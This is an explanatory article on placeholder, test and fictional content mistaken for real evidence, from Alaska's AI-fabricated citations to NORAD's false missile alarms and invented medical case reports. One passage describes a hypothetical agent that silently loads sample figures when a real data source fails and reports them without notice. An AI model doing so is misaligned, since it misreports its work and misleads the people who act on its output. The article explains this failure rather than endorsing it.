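# Placeholder, test and demonstration content mistaken for real evidence

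## What mock content is and how it comes to be treated as evidence

Mock content is text, data or results that don't describe anything real. People make it to fill a gap in a draft, test software, demonstrate a product or teach a class. AI tools also produce it when they invent a detail and present it as fact. Most of it is harmless, and much of it is useful. It causes harm when someone later mistakes it for a real finding and puts it in a court filing, a patient's file or a government decision.

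In a small example from October 2024, Alaska's State Board of Education adopted a resolution directing the state education department to write a model policy restricting cellphones in schools during class hours. Bryan Zadalis, the department's spokesperson, wrote the draft. Deena Bishop, the state's education commissioner, then put it into a generative AI platform, in Zadalis's words "just to see if it could be helpful in finding additional sources". The department posted a version on its website before the board met. Claire Stremple of the Alaska Beacon, a nonprofit news organisation, found that four of the six citations in the posted version were to studies that do not exist. The Juneau Empire ran her story as *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024).

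Stremple asked the department to produce the studies. Zadalis answered that many of the sources were "placeholders" that staff had used while they reviewed the final ones, and that many people there had become used to working this way. Bishop, however, described the document as a first draft that the department had posted in error. She said she had used AI to create the citations but had noticed the problem before the meeting and sent board members correct ones.

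The correction was only partial. The version that Bishop said the board voted on still credited the American Psychological Association with a 2019 study that does not exist. It used that study to support a claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The new citation for the claim led to a real study of mental health, which did not look at academic outcomes and found no direct correlation between phone use and depression or loneliness.

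Bishop said there was "nothing nefarious" in the mistakes and that they had caused no discernible harm. She may well be right about the harm, because the draft policy that the board released the following January recommended restrictions to school districts without requiring them, according to KTOO's *State education board releases proposed statewide cell phone policy* (2025), a report from Juneau's public radio station. The case is still worth examining because almost every stage of it is visible.

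### Five steps from invention to evidence

Mock content usually becomes evidence in this order:

1. A person or a tool makes the content.
2. Its marker disappears, or never existed. A marker is any sign, visible or machine-readable, that tells a reader or a program what a piece of content is.
3. A check misses it.
4. It enters a record, meaning a file, database, publication or ruling that others rely on as true.
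5. Others rely on it or copy it.

In the Alaska case, the AI platform generated the mock content. Among other things, it invented an article titled "Banning mobile phones improves student performance: Evidence from a quasi-experiment" and attributed it to *Computers in Human Behavior*, a real journal. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, reviewed the citations for the Beacon and recognised the pattern of a real journal and a plausible name with no paper behind them.

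Nothing in the document marked these citations as unverified or disclosed that anyone had used AI, so "placeholders" is an odd word for them. Someone who types a placeholder knows that it is empty and means to come back to it. By Zadalis's account, Bishop had gone to the platform looking for real sources, and what she got looked real. The word describes how the department thought of the citations once a reporter was asking about them, but probably not how they got into the document.

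The reference list included web addresses, and anyone who clicked the one beside the article on banning phones would have quickly seen that something was wrong, because it led to a paper called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook". Bishop's review before the meeting caught some of the false citations but missed the 2019 study, and the faulty version stayed on the website until the Beacon asked about it. The board knew about the technology, having heard presentations on generative AI in education the day before it took up the resolution, according to the Alaska Department of Education and Early Development's press release *State Board of Education Approves Cell Phone Model Policy Resolution* (2024).

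The board's vote made the resolution a record, and after that its references hardly mattered. In the same press release, two weeks before the Beacon's story ran, the department described the resolution as "supported by substantial research". Governor Mike Dunleavy added that research had demonstrated clear improvements in learning when schools keep phones out of class. The press release contains no citations, so its readers had no false reference to notice and no particular reason to look for one.

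The department's correction led to another error, which was then copied. In the updated reference list, the department had replaced a nonexistent article in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* with a real one from the *Malaysian Online Journal of Educational Technology*. In *Alaska State Board of Education passes resolution*, David Boyle, an education writer for the news site Must Read Alaska, then told readers that the Malaysian journal had confirmed the board's view. He quoted it as finding that students distracted by phones "perform worse on assessments than those who were not distracted". But the study appears to have been about something else. In *The Relationship between Smartphone Use and Academic Performance*, Ng, Hassan and colleagues (2017) had 176 students at one Malaysian university record for seven days how much they used their phones for learning. Those who used them more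 for university learning activities had lower grade averages. The abstract does not compare distracted with undistracted students, and the phone use it describes is for study, which is close to the opposite of distraction. Boyle most likely took the finding from the resolution.

### Kinds of mock content, and what it is not

A placeholder is mock content that someone puts in a document or data field to replace later, such as "Author, 20XX" where a reference will go. Test data are records that engineers run through software to see whether it works, such as an invented customer with an invented order. They cause trouble mainly when they get into a live system, one whose outputs people act on. Demonstration output is what a product shows a prospective buyer, for example a chart of invented sales. Teaching examples include the fictional medical cases that some journals have printed for training.

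Simulated data are harder to classify. Researchers legitimately generate artificial measurements to test whether a statistical method works, and the results are real evidence about the method but not about patients or schools. The measurements in effect become mock content when someone treats them as observations.

The remaining kind is false content that an AI language model generates and presents as fact, usually called hallucination. One common form is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper or report that does not exist. The best-known examples are the invented court cases that lawyers have put before judges, and Pavlick compared the Alaska document to one of them.

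Forgery differs from mock content because a forger intends to deceive. The two can look identical on the page, so telling them apart requires evidence of what people knew and wanted. In the Alaska case, that evidence suggests an accident. *Incident 915* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists the intent as "unintentional", but software assigned that classification, so it deserves little weight. The links are better evidence, because somebody who set out to fool a school board would not have printed a working web address for a paper about Facebook. Labelling mock content can prevent accidents, but a forger will remove the label. Intent can also change over time. A person who learns that a citation is invented and leaves it in place has moved some way towards forgery, however the citation originated.

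Ordinary error is also different, because somebody misreports something real. The incident database's entry contains a mild example, the allegation that Bishop used AI to draft a cellphone policy. The document was actually a resolution asking for a policy, and Zadalis drafted it.

The department's corrections produced a more serious problem. For the claim about banning phones in schools, it substituted a real meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Sunday, Adesope and Maarhuis (2021), in *The effects of smartphone addiction on learning*, combined 44 studies with 147,943 participants in 16 countries. They found a correlation of −0.12 between smartphone addiction and learning, which means that differences in one account for about 1.4 per cent of the differences in the other. But all the participants were college students, and the study examined addiction rather than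 school bans. Replacing mock content with an ordinary error is an improvement, since a reader can now open the paper and see the mismatch, but the claim in the resolution was no better supported than before.

### Why a realistic placeholder is worse than a blank

Whether a placeholder is mistaken for real data depends largely on what it looks like. Suppose a clinic keeps a table of its patients' dates of birth. Two patients were born in 1980 and 1990, and nobody knows when the third was born. If the clerk leaves the third field empty, software that calculates the average age at the end of 2024 can either skip the gap, which gives 39, or stop and report it. If the clerk enters 1 January 1900 because the form requires a date, the software accepts it as valid without an error message and computes an age of 124, which raises the average to about 67.

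The 1900 date is an in-band value, meaning a placeholder stored in the same field as the real data and in the same format, so software and readers cannot tell it apart from a valid entry. Leaving the field empty avoids this, as does recording "date unknown" in a second column. A careful reader might still catch the error here, since few people live to 124. If the clerk had typed 1 January 1970, the age would be plausible and the error would probably go unnoticed.

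A fabricated citation is an in-band value in prose. It has an author, year, title, journal and web address in the right order, so it looks like every other entry in the list. If the Alaska draft had contained the words "SOURCE NEEDED" in four places, the department could have credibly called them placeholders, and board members would have seen the gaps without clicking any links.

### Language models and agents

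A language model is an AI system that writes text by assigning a probability to every fragment that might come next, selecting one, adding it and repeating the process. The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of writing, including many reference lists, so the model is very good at producing text that looks like a citation. It can do this without looking the citation up. Many products now connect the model to a search engine, which helps, but a user cannot always tell which parts of an answer came from the search. Pavlick suggested that people treat these tools as a substitute for search because typing into a box and getting answers feels the same with both. Bishop seems to have used hers this way.

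An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as running code or searching files. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a monthly sales report, and the program it writes to fetch the figures can't connect to the company's database. If the program loads sample figures instead, with no note of this in the finished report, that is a silent fallback. The term means substituting invented or other data, without notice, when the real source fails. The alternative is to fail closed, which means stopping and reporting what is missing. A silent fallback is troublesome because it both creates mock content and removes the marker that would identify it, in a task that no person may be watching. Conventional programs do this too, and did so long before language models existed.

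### Origin and evidential status

The evidential status of a piece of content, meaning whether it reports anything real, does not depend on who or what made it. The Alaska case therefore does not show that AI-written text is itself the problem. A language model can write an accurate summary of a meeting that took place, and a doctor can carefully write, without software, a case history of a patient who never lived. Sorting documents by origin would discard the accurate summary and keep the invented case history.

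Whether something counts as evidence for a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. The Anchorage Daily News editorial *Alaska education commissioner's AI blunder has lessons for us* (2024) found it ironic that the citations were bogus when, in its view, ample real data favoured limits on phones. Beland and Murphy's *Ill Communication* (2016) is a real study similar to the invented one on banning phones. It surveyed schools in four English cities about their phone policies and compared changes in exam results between schools that introduced bans and schools that did not. Results rose after a ban by about 0.07 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 53rd percentile. The lowest-achieving students accounted for the gains.

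The invented title made a claim that has some real support, but it was still useless as evidence. If the board had been given Beland and Murphy's paper, members could have learned that the average gain was small, that it went mostly to struggling students, and that it came from England, and they could have argued about whether any of that applies to Alaska. An invented reference has only a title that matches the view of the person citing it, with no method to question or effect size to weigh.

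Labels tend to deal with origin, perhaps because origin is easier to state. The Alaska department later published guidance for school districts on AI, which KTOO covered in *Alaska education department publishes guidelines on developing AI policies in schools*. The guidance includes a disclaimer that generative AI helped to write it, according to AccuTrain's *Alaska's New AI guidelines for Schools*. The cellphone resolution had no such disclaimer. Even with one, board members would not have known which four of the six citations to distrust. They would have needed each citation's provenance, the recorded history of where it came from and how it was made, and a note of whether anyone had opened the link.

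## Test data and default values in live systems

Ordinary software was making mock content look real decades before language models existed. It does this in two main ways. Sometimes test messages and real messages travel through the same channel, and the recipient has to work out which kind has arrived. In other cases, the value that fills an empty field or replaces a real one during a test is an in-band value, like the clinic's 1 January 1900. In a live system, people may act on such a value within minutes.

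Some of the best evidence on test data and default values in live systems comes from the US missile warning system. The military, two senators and Congress's auditors investigated its false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and recorded what the messages contained and how operators responded. Companies that mix up test and real data rarely publish such detailed accounts.

### The simulated attack at NORAD

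NORAD, then the North American Air Defense Command, is a joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for attacks on the continent. In 1979 its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, relied on the 427M computer system, which collected reports from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that engineers were still developing the system while it did this job, and that they tested software on the live machines.

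On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). The operators could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, so they began the alert procedures for a mass missile raid. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, says the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles.

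Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre both received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officials there noticed that the two sets of data didn't match. The early-warning satellites were working normally and had registered no launches matching those on the display, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. According to Brown, an emergency conference of military officials judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

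The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data on the live side and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. Several commands were assessing the warning at once, so the two accounts may give times for different decisions. On either timing, the check that worked was a comparison with a source that the test data could not reach. Studying the display more closely would probably have helped much less, because the simulation was designed to look like an attack.

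By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war had taken off without the president. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave American diplomats talking points for briefing NATO allies on the incident. It mentioned the fighters and stressed that none had carried nuclear weapons, but it did not mention the command plane.

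How the simulation got into the regular warning display is less clear than many retellings suggest. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because the simulation was already running as a test of the 427M computers and somehow moved into the display. After NORAD investigators had spent about four months on the question, its commander, General James Hartinger, told the air force's chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger (1980) left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

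*Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article by a US Air Force public affairs writer, Smith, gives a more confident account, in which the testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system by mistake. This may be right, but the article also says that military commands notified the president and that the United States readied its nuclear forces. Two weeks after the event, Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force, and that officials had seen no need for the conference that would have included the president. His memo is a much better source, although he had an obvious interest in reassuring Carter.

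Brown wrote that a new rule barred staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned, and that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. That seems optimistic for a rule that people under pressure had to remember. NORAD evidently wanted something stronger, because it later spent $16 million on a second set of computers in Colorado Springs that did the same work as those in the mountain.

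*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists the new site as "electrically and physically separated" from Cheyenne Mountain. The site began work on 29 September 1980. The Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency had approved it in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. After the move, an engineer who made the same mistake with the same simulation would send nothing to Strategic Air Command, because no wire connected it to the site.

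However, separating one set of computers did not separate the whole network. On 5 March 1980, staff were using simulation tapes to check a new radar site. After two successful tests, equipment identified a simulated target as a real one in the third, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memo to the defense secretary. The memo discounted the result because the site was not yet operational. But radars feed the warning system, so a simulated missile can enter it through any of them.

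### The drill in Hawaii

The NORAD operators saw a simulation that was not labeled as one. In Hawaii in 2018, the people in the room heard a recording that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill."

At 8:05 on the morning of 13 January, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began a missile drill by telephoning the incoming shift and posing as US Pacific Command, according to *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, a post from NPSTC, a federation of public safety organisations. The supervisor played a recording that contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill", which belongs in a real alert.

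Most of the staff understood that this was practice, but the officer at the terminal that sends public alerts later told the agency he had believed the emergency was real. He opened a menu that held templates for both live and test alerts, and chose a live one. According to preliminary findings by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the software then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked yes. At 8:07 phones and television screens across the state showed a warning that a ballistic missile was heading for Hawaii and that people should take shelter at once. It ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

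The menu and the prompt were both poor, and the prompt's wording suited a test as well as it suited a message to the entire state. Clearer menus protect against accidental clicks, but if the officer's account is true, he sent the alert because he believed a missile was coming. In that case, he would have clicked yes even if the prompt had read "This will send a real missile warning to everyone in Hawaii".

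The FCC had been unable to interview the officer when it gave its first findings, so it had only his statement to the emergency management agency. In its final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), the FCC accepted that he had believed the threat was real. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the main human error was that someone had missed or misunderstood the words that identified the exercise as a test.

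Two other designs would probably have prevented the false alert. Staff could have practised on a terminal with no connection to the public system, where choosing the wrong template would not have alerted the public. Or the software could have required a second officer to approve each live alert. The officer's colleagues had heard the word "exercise" and understood that this was a drill, so one of them would very likely have refused.

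The agency noticed the mistake quickly but was slow to correct it. It took 13 minutes to post the first authoritative correction on social media, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. A correction through the alert system, which would reach the same phones as the warning, took 38 minutes, the FCC told Congress. The officers at Strategic Air Command in 1979 had their own satellite feed and used it within a minute, but most people in Hawaii had no independent way to check a message that came from their government in the correct official format.

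### The price of $123.47

On the evening of 3 July 2017, after the US stock market had closed three hours early for the Independence Day holiday, test data caused several financial websites to show Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all trading at exactly $123.47. Finextra's *Test data blamed for wild swings in Nasdaq listed stocks* reported more than a dozen major companies at that price. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* put the number of affected securities at 24.

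The figure came from a test. Nasdaq, which lists these companies, said that test data went out every day over the feed that supplies prices to outside firms. Some of those firms, including Google and Bloomberg's parent company, then displayed the test prices as real, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017). Nasdaq blamed the recipients, saying they had "improperly propagated" the data.

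Nasdaq had a point, since the test was routine and the providers had presumably handled it on other days. The early close may explain why this day was different, though that is a guess from the timing. A provider whose software used the clock to decide when to ignore the feed could have treated the afternoon's test messages as trading. Whatever the cause, a shared channel like this is safe only if every recipient correctly filters out the test messages every day, and the sender can't see whether they do.

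The test price made the problem worse because it was a plausible share price, so software that calculates percentage changes had no basis for rejecting it. For a stock that had closed at $4, the change to $123.47 looked like a gain of nearly 3,000 per cent, and for one at $950 it looked like a fall of 87 per cent. A stock that had closed at $125 would have appeared to fall by about 1 per cent, which few people would have noticed.

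A person could spot the error by noticing that a dozen unrelated companies had the same price, but someone who checked only one stock would have missed this clue. If the test had used an impossible share price, such as a negative number, or made-up company symbols like those some registries reserve for examples, a careless provider would have displayed obvious nonsense or nothing at all.

The consequences appear to have been small, partly because the market was closed. DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* reports that bewildered clients called finance houses in Asia, but that Nasdaq said nobody had completed a trade at the false prices.

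### Zeros in a missile warning

NORAD also provides an instructive example of a bad default value. Seven months after the simulated attack, it had another problem while no simulation was running. The trouble began with a message that NORAD sent all day to check that its lines were working.

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that it could reach them. Any text would have worked, but according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

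Those zeros were placeholders, but zero was also a valid missile count. It could mean that the sensors had scanned for missiles and detected none, or that the message was filler with no count entered. The command posts did not need to distinguish the two on an ordinary day, so the design seemed to work.

A device called a multiplexer assembled and sent each message. One of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, in different positions for different command posts. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

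At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches because the screens showed data coming in from the sensors but not the data going out to other posts. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Strategic Air Command's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

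All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Their sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and Strategic Air Command received another false warning and sent its crews to their bombers again.

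If the filler message had been an ordinary line test with no field for the number of missiles, the same faulty chip would have produced a garbled line test. A technician would have had to fix it, but there would have been no reason to alert the bomber crews. NORAD afterwards replaced the filler with a message about the state of the communications system, and set an alarm to sound in its own command post if a message with missile numbers went out.

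Other repairs applied later in the chain. NORAD added programs to compare each outgoing message with its input, and a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to the aircraft. These checks are useful, but they catch false warnings that already exist, while the new message format prevented a damaged line check from becoming a false warning.

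The evidence against the chip was also weaker than is often assumed. Investigators named it as the cause, but Brown had reported to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again under test, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. If investigators had picked the wrong part, replacing it would not have fixed the fault. The change of format would still have helped, because it removed the missile count from the line check, so no component could put twos in it there.

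### What the repairs changed

In all these cases, the people who produced the mock content knew what it was. NORAD's engineers knew that their attack was simulated, Nasdaq knew that $123.47 was a test price, and the supervisor in Hawaii knew that no missile was coming. The people who were later misled had only the message to go on. The Alaska education commissioner's citations were different because the person who obtained them had apparently been looking for real sources.

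Better wording can only do so much to prevent such mistakes. The Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that, after the Hawaii alert, the FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills. This sensible advice would have removed the contradiction in that recording. But the recording already included the right words three times, and the person who most needed to take them in did not. Hawaii's investigators blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC. Hawaii's emergency management agency told the FCC that it was working with its supplier to build more safeguards into the software.

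Keeping test data separate from real data has the longest record as a safeguard, although the evidence is imperfect. A team formed after the 1979 incident was still responsible for this decades later. Smith describes its 18 members setting up about 150 tests and exercises a year, with at least six of them working on each and all participants on a shared call. According to Smith, no test the team supervised had caused an incident since 1980. The account comes from the air force's own publicity, and the same article is unreliable about 1979, so an auditor's figure would be better.

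The auditors who did go back were less positive. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued despite the repairs, according to a summary of its testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. The two accounts can both be true, because satellites sometimes detect natural heat sources that look like a missile launch, and handling test data carefully can't prevent that.

A second set of computers is also expensive, and few organisations would spend $16 million to keep their test data separate. NORAD did not need a second site to change its line check. It only had to stop using a blank attack warning to test the line.

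## Teaching cases, sample references and hoax papers cited as real research

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, prints a realistic sample reference in its author guidelines to show how to cite a journal article. For years, the sample cited "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, a made-up article in volume 163 (2000) of a made-up journal, the *Journal of Science Communications*.

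The sample reference misled nobody on the guidelines page, where the surrounding text made its purpose obvious. But by October 2017, the Web of Science, a database of citations between papers, listed 398 citations of it.

### An article that nobody wrote

Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, noticed the sample reference because he once had a colleague called John van de Geer. He tried to find the article and couldn't. The surname differed from his colleague's by one letter, the only journal with a similar title had started in 2002, and volume 163 seemed very high for a field whose journals usually publish one volume a year. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor who develops citation analysis software, then worked out where the citations came from.

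Nearly 90 per cent were in conference proceedings. Almost two thirds of those were in Elsevier's Procedia series, for which conference organisers choose and review the papers. Harzing found the likely explanation on the website of a renewable energy conference, which offered authors a complete dummy paper as a template. Its reference list included Van der Geer. Authors were supposed to type over everything, but some probably kept the sample reference as a model while they formatted their own, then forgot to delete it.

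The position of the reference supports this. Harzing had access to 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited the phantom, and in nine of them it was first or last in the reference list, where a leftover would most likely be. Some papers also still listed the template's sample book and sample chapter. The mistake was rare: Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers since 2009, and Harzing's percentages imply that about 240 of them, or 0.3 per cent, cited the phantom.

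Forgetting to delete a line doesn't explain every case, because eight of the 12 papers cited Van der Geer in the text to support a specific statement. Across the papers she examined, these statements were about topics such as semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs. About 40 of the papers citing the phantom reference were in established journals.

Harzing suspects that the sample reference gets cited because of numbered references, possibly combined with a software bug. In this style the text contains only a number such as "[1]", so neither the author nor the editor sees a name that looks out of place. If the sample stays at the top of the list, it becomes number 1, and any sentence that cites "[1]" points to it.

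Her follow-up two years later, *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019), fits this idea rather well. Total citations had passed 500, although the yearly number had fallen since Elsevier closed the two Procedia series responsible for most of them. Journal articles hadn't improved, and 19 more cited the phantom in 2018 and 2019. Harzing could read 11 of them. Eight used the phantom to support a statement, all eight had numbered references, and in six it was number 1. The papers that only listed it used names and years in the text, so citing it would have meant typing "Van der Geer" into a sentence about something else. The sample is small, and Harzing still calls this part of the explanation a hunch. If she is right, the other reference numbers in some of these papers may also be off by one, which would be a worse problem than a single phantom reference.

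Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn and corrected papers, asked several of the citing researchers what had happened. All of them called it a mistake, according to the site's *The “phantom reference”*, and one thought that the phantom had replaced a similar reference. Another asked the publisher for a correction and got it, which corrected one of the several hundred citations.

In the comments under that story, a teacher recalled including a sample assignment in the syllabus to show the format. One student then wrote "sample homework" at the top of every assignment for a semester. The teacher could see at once what had happened because the student had copied the label along with the format. Elsevier's sample had no such label. When Elsevier revised it, it changed the year from 2000 to 2010, which only made the article look more recent.

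### A disease with a warning in the text

An explanation on the surrounding page can get lost, so the obvious remedy is to put it inside the document. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did that in early 2024 to test whether chatbots would filter out false medical information. She and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

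The team planted many warnings. Osmanovic Thunström chose the disease's name because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition, she told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker for *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026), a report in *Nature*. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and both his university and its home, Nova City in California, are fictitious. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy, and the funding was credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", according to Mind Matters, a technology news site. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* also lists the University of Fellowship of the Ring as a funder. At least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

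By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers followed questions that mentioned bixonimania by name. Others followed questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and these are more worrying because a person with an ordinary complaint could have learned of the made-up disease from the chatbot. The answers date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how current models would respond.

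People also missed the warnings in the preprints. Three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited them as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, according to the Nurse.org article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. *Cureus* retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. The researchers can hardly have read the preprints, and may have taken the reference from a chatbot or somebody else's list. The journal's reviewers evidently didn't open the preprints either.

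A reference lists a paper's authors, year, title, journal and page numbers, but has no place to say that the paper is made up. It leaves out the sentence in the text that says so, the joke in the acknowledgements and the fictitious funder. The bixonimania team had also put clues in the names and title, which a reference does include. But a reader needs to know the right language to see that the lead author's name means "lying loser", and a foreign-looking surname is no reason to doubt a paper. To anyone who read only the *Cureus* paper, the preprints would have looked much like its other sources.

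The preprint server has since taken both papers down. That is reasonable, but it also removed the plainest warning, which was in the papers themselves. Unless the server left a notice in their place, a reader who follows the reference will now find a missing page, which is common enough with real papers that it may not raise suspicion.

### Fictional patients in a medical journal

The columns in *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, were harder to detect because they contained no jokes. Since 2000 the journal had run short articles connected to the Canadian Paediatric Surveillance Program, through which about 2,700 doctors report rare childhood conditions. A typical column described a patient, then gave "learning points" with statistics and observations from the programme. On 23 February 2026 the journal issued corrections to 138 of them and said that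 every patient described was fictional. Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* explained what had gone wrong, and Medical Brief's *Journal admits case reports published for 25 years are fiction* republished the story at length.

Joan Robinson, the editor-in-chief, said that the journal decided at the outset to use fictional cases to protect patients' confidentiality. But from 2001 until at least 2012, its published instructions to authors described the cases as "short clinical examples" drawn from the surveys, according to *‘Deeply troubling’*, an investigation by the Investigative Journalism Bureau, a reporting group at the University of Toronto. A document dated 2015 called for "a fictional case", but as late as the September before the corrections, authors had to follow a link to find that wording. The main text of the guidelines still called for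 a clinical example from one of the studies and didn't mention fiction.

In the years when the journal had a disclaimer, readers were even less likely to find it, since people who look up a medical article don't normally read the instructions to its author. The articles themselves carried no disclaimer, and neither did the copies in PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free archive, so this was not quite a case of a citation losing one.

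The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Separating fact from fiction* (2026) defends the columns as teaching tools, not "case reports" in the usual sense, and says the programme had asked its investigators to invent the cases. It says that nobody meant to mislead, but concedes that readers understandably assumed the cases were real and apologises for failing to tell them otherwise. The Investigative Journalism Bureau found some support for this account when it contacted 18 contributors, several of whom said they had intentionally written fiction for teaching.

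David Juurlink, a professor of medicine and paediatrics at the University of Toronto, does not object to fictional teaching cases as long as the journal labels them as fiction when it publishes them. He argues, with a particular column in mind, that an unlabelled fictional story in the format of a case report is "functionally indistinguishable from fabrication in the scientific record". He seems right about the effect on readers, whatever the authors intended.

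### Baby Boy Blue

*Baby boy blue* (Rieder and Koren, 2010) described a one-week-old boy who arrived at an emergency department lethargic and breathing slowly. His mother had been taking codeine, an opioid painkiller that the body converts into morphine, and the column presented him as poisoned through her breast milk. It also described a five-year-old sister born in Sri Lanka and a three-year-old brother born by caesarean section. Years later, in a taxi in Ottawa, Juurlink asked Michael Rieder about the case, and Rieder replied, "Oh, we made it up." Ben Taub reported this in *The New Yorker* in January 2026, and SNT Gatchaman excerpted the article at length on an online health forum. The journal issued corrections within weeks of the article.

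The column mattered because there was so little other evidence. In 2006 Gideon Koren, a well-known toxicologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had reported in *The Lancet* on a real baby who died at 13 days old. The mother had taken codeine, and Koren's team concluded that she was an "ultra-rapid metaboliser", someone whose body makes unusually large amounts of morphine from it. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada then cautioned nursing mothers against codeine, according to The Canadian Press' *The fallout of a Lancet study retracted* (2026).

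Juurlink doubted that breast milk could carry so much of the drug. *Codeine and Metabolite Concentrations in the Breastfed Neonate* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had measured at most 2.2 micrograms of morphine per litre in the blood of breastfed newborns whose mothers took codeine, while the baby in the *Lancet* report had 70. Only the Baby Boy Blue case shook his confidence. He called it "extremely compelling" because the clinical data were so clear and plentiful, but the case was fictional and its authors could choose the data.

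The forum's quotation from the column gives the boy's morphine level as 55 micrograms per millilitre, nearly 800 times the level in the baby who died. Somebody probably wrote micrograms for nanograms, but even 55 nanograms per millilitre would be 25 times the highest level in the earlier research. The boy was invented, so there is no laboratory result that could settle the question.

The Investigative Journalism Bureau says that the column "drove years of warnings" about codeine and breastfeeding. This probably overstates the column's influence. Koren said that the US Food and Drug Administration had changed its labelling because of the *Lancet* report, and the American Academy of Pediatrics cited that report too when it advised against codeine in 2013. The column added an apparent second case. By Juurlink's count, the published case descriptions were the *Lancet* report, two other articles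 about the same baby, and Baby Boy Blue. A doctor who found all four might have seen a pattern even though they described only one real baby.

Taub also found the column cited in at least one court case and in a doctoral thesis. The forum identifies a 2016 Finnish thesis on oxycodone, another opioid, whose author wrote that Rieder and Koren "reported a case" and went on to discuss the mother's genes. That is a fair summary of the column as printed. A careful student who read the whole column would have written the same thing, whereas the people who cited bixonimania could have avoided their mistake by reading the papers closely.

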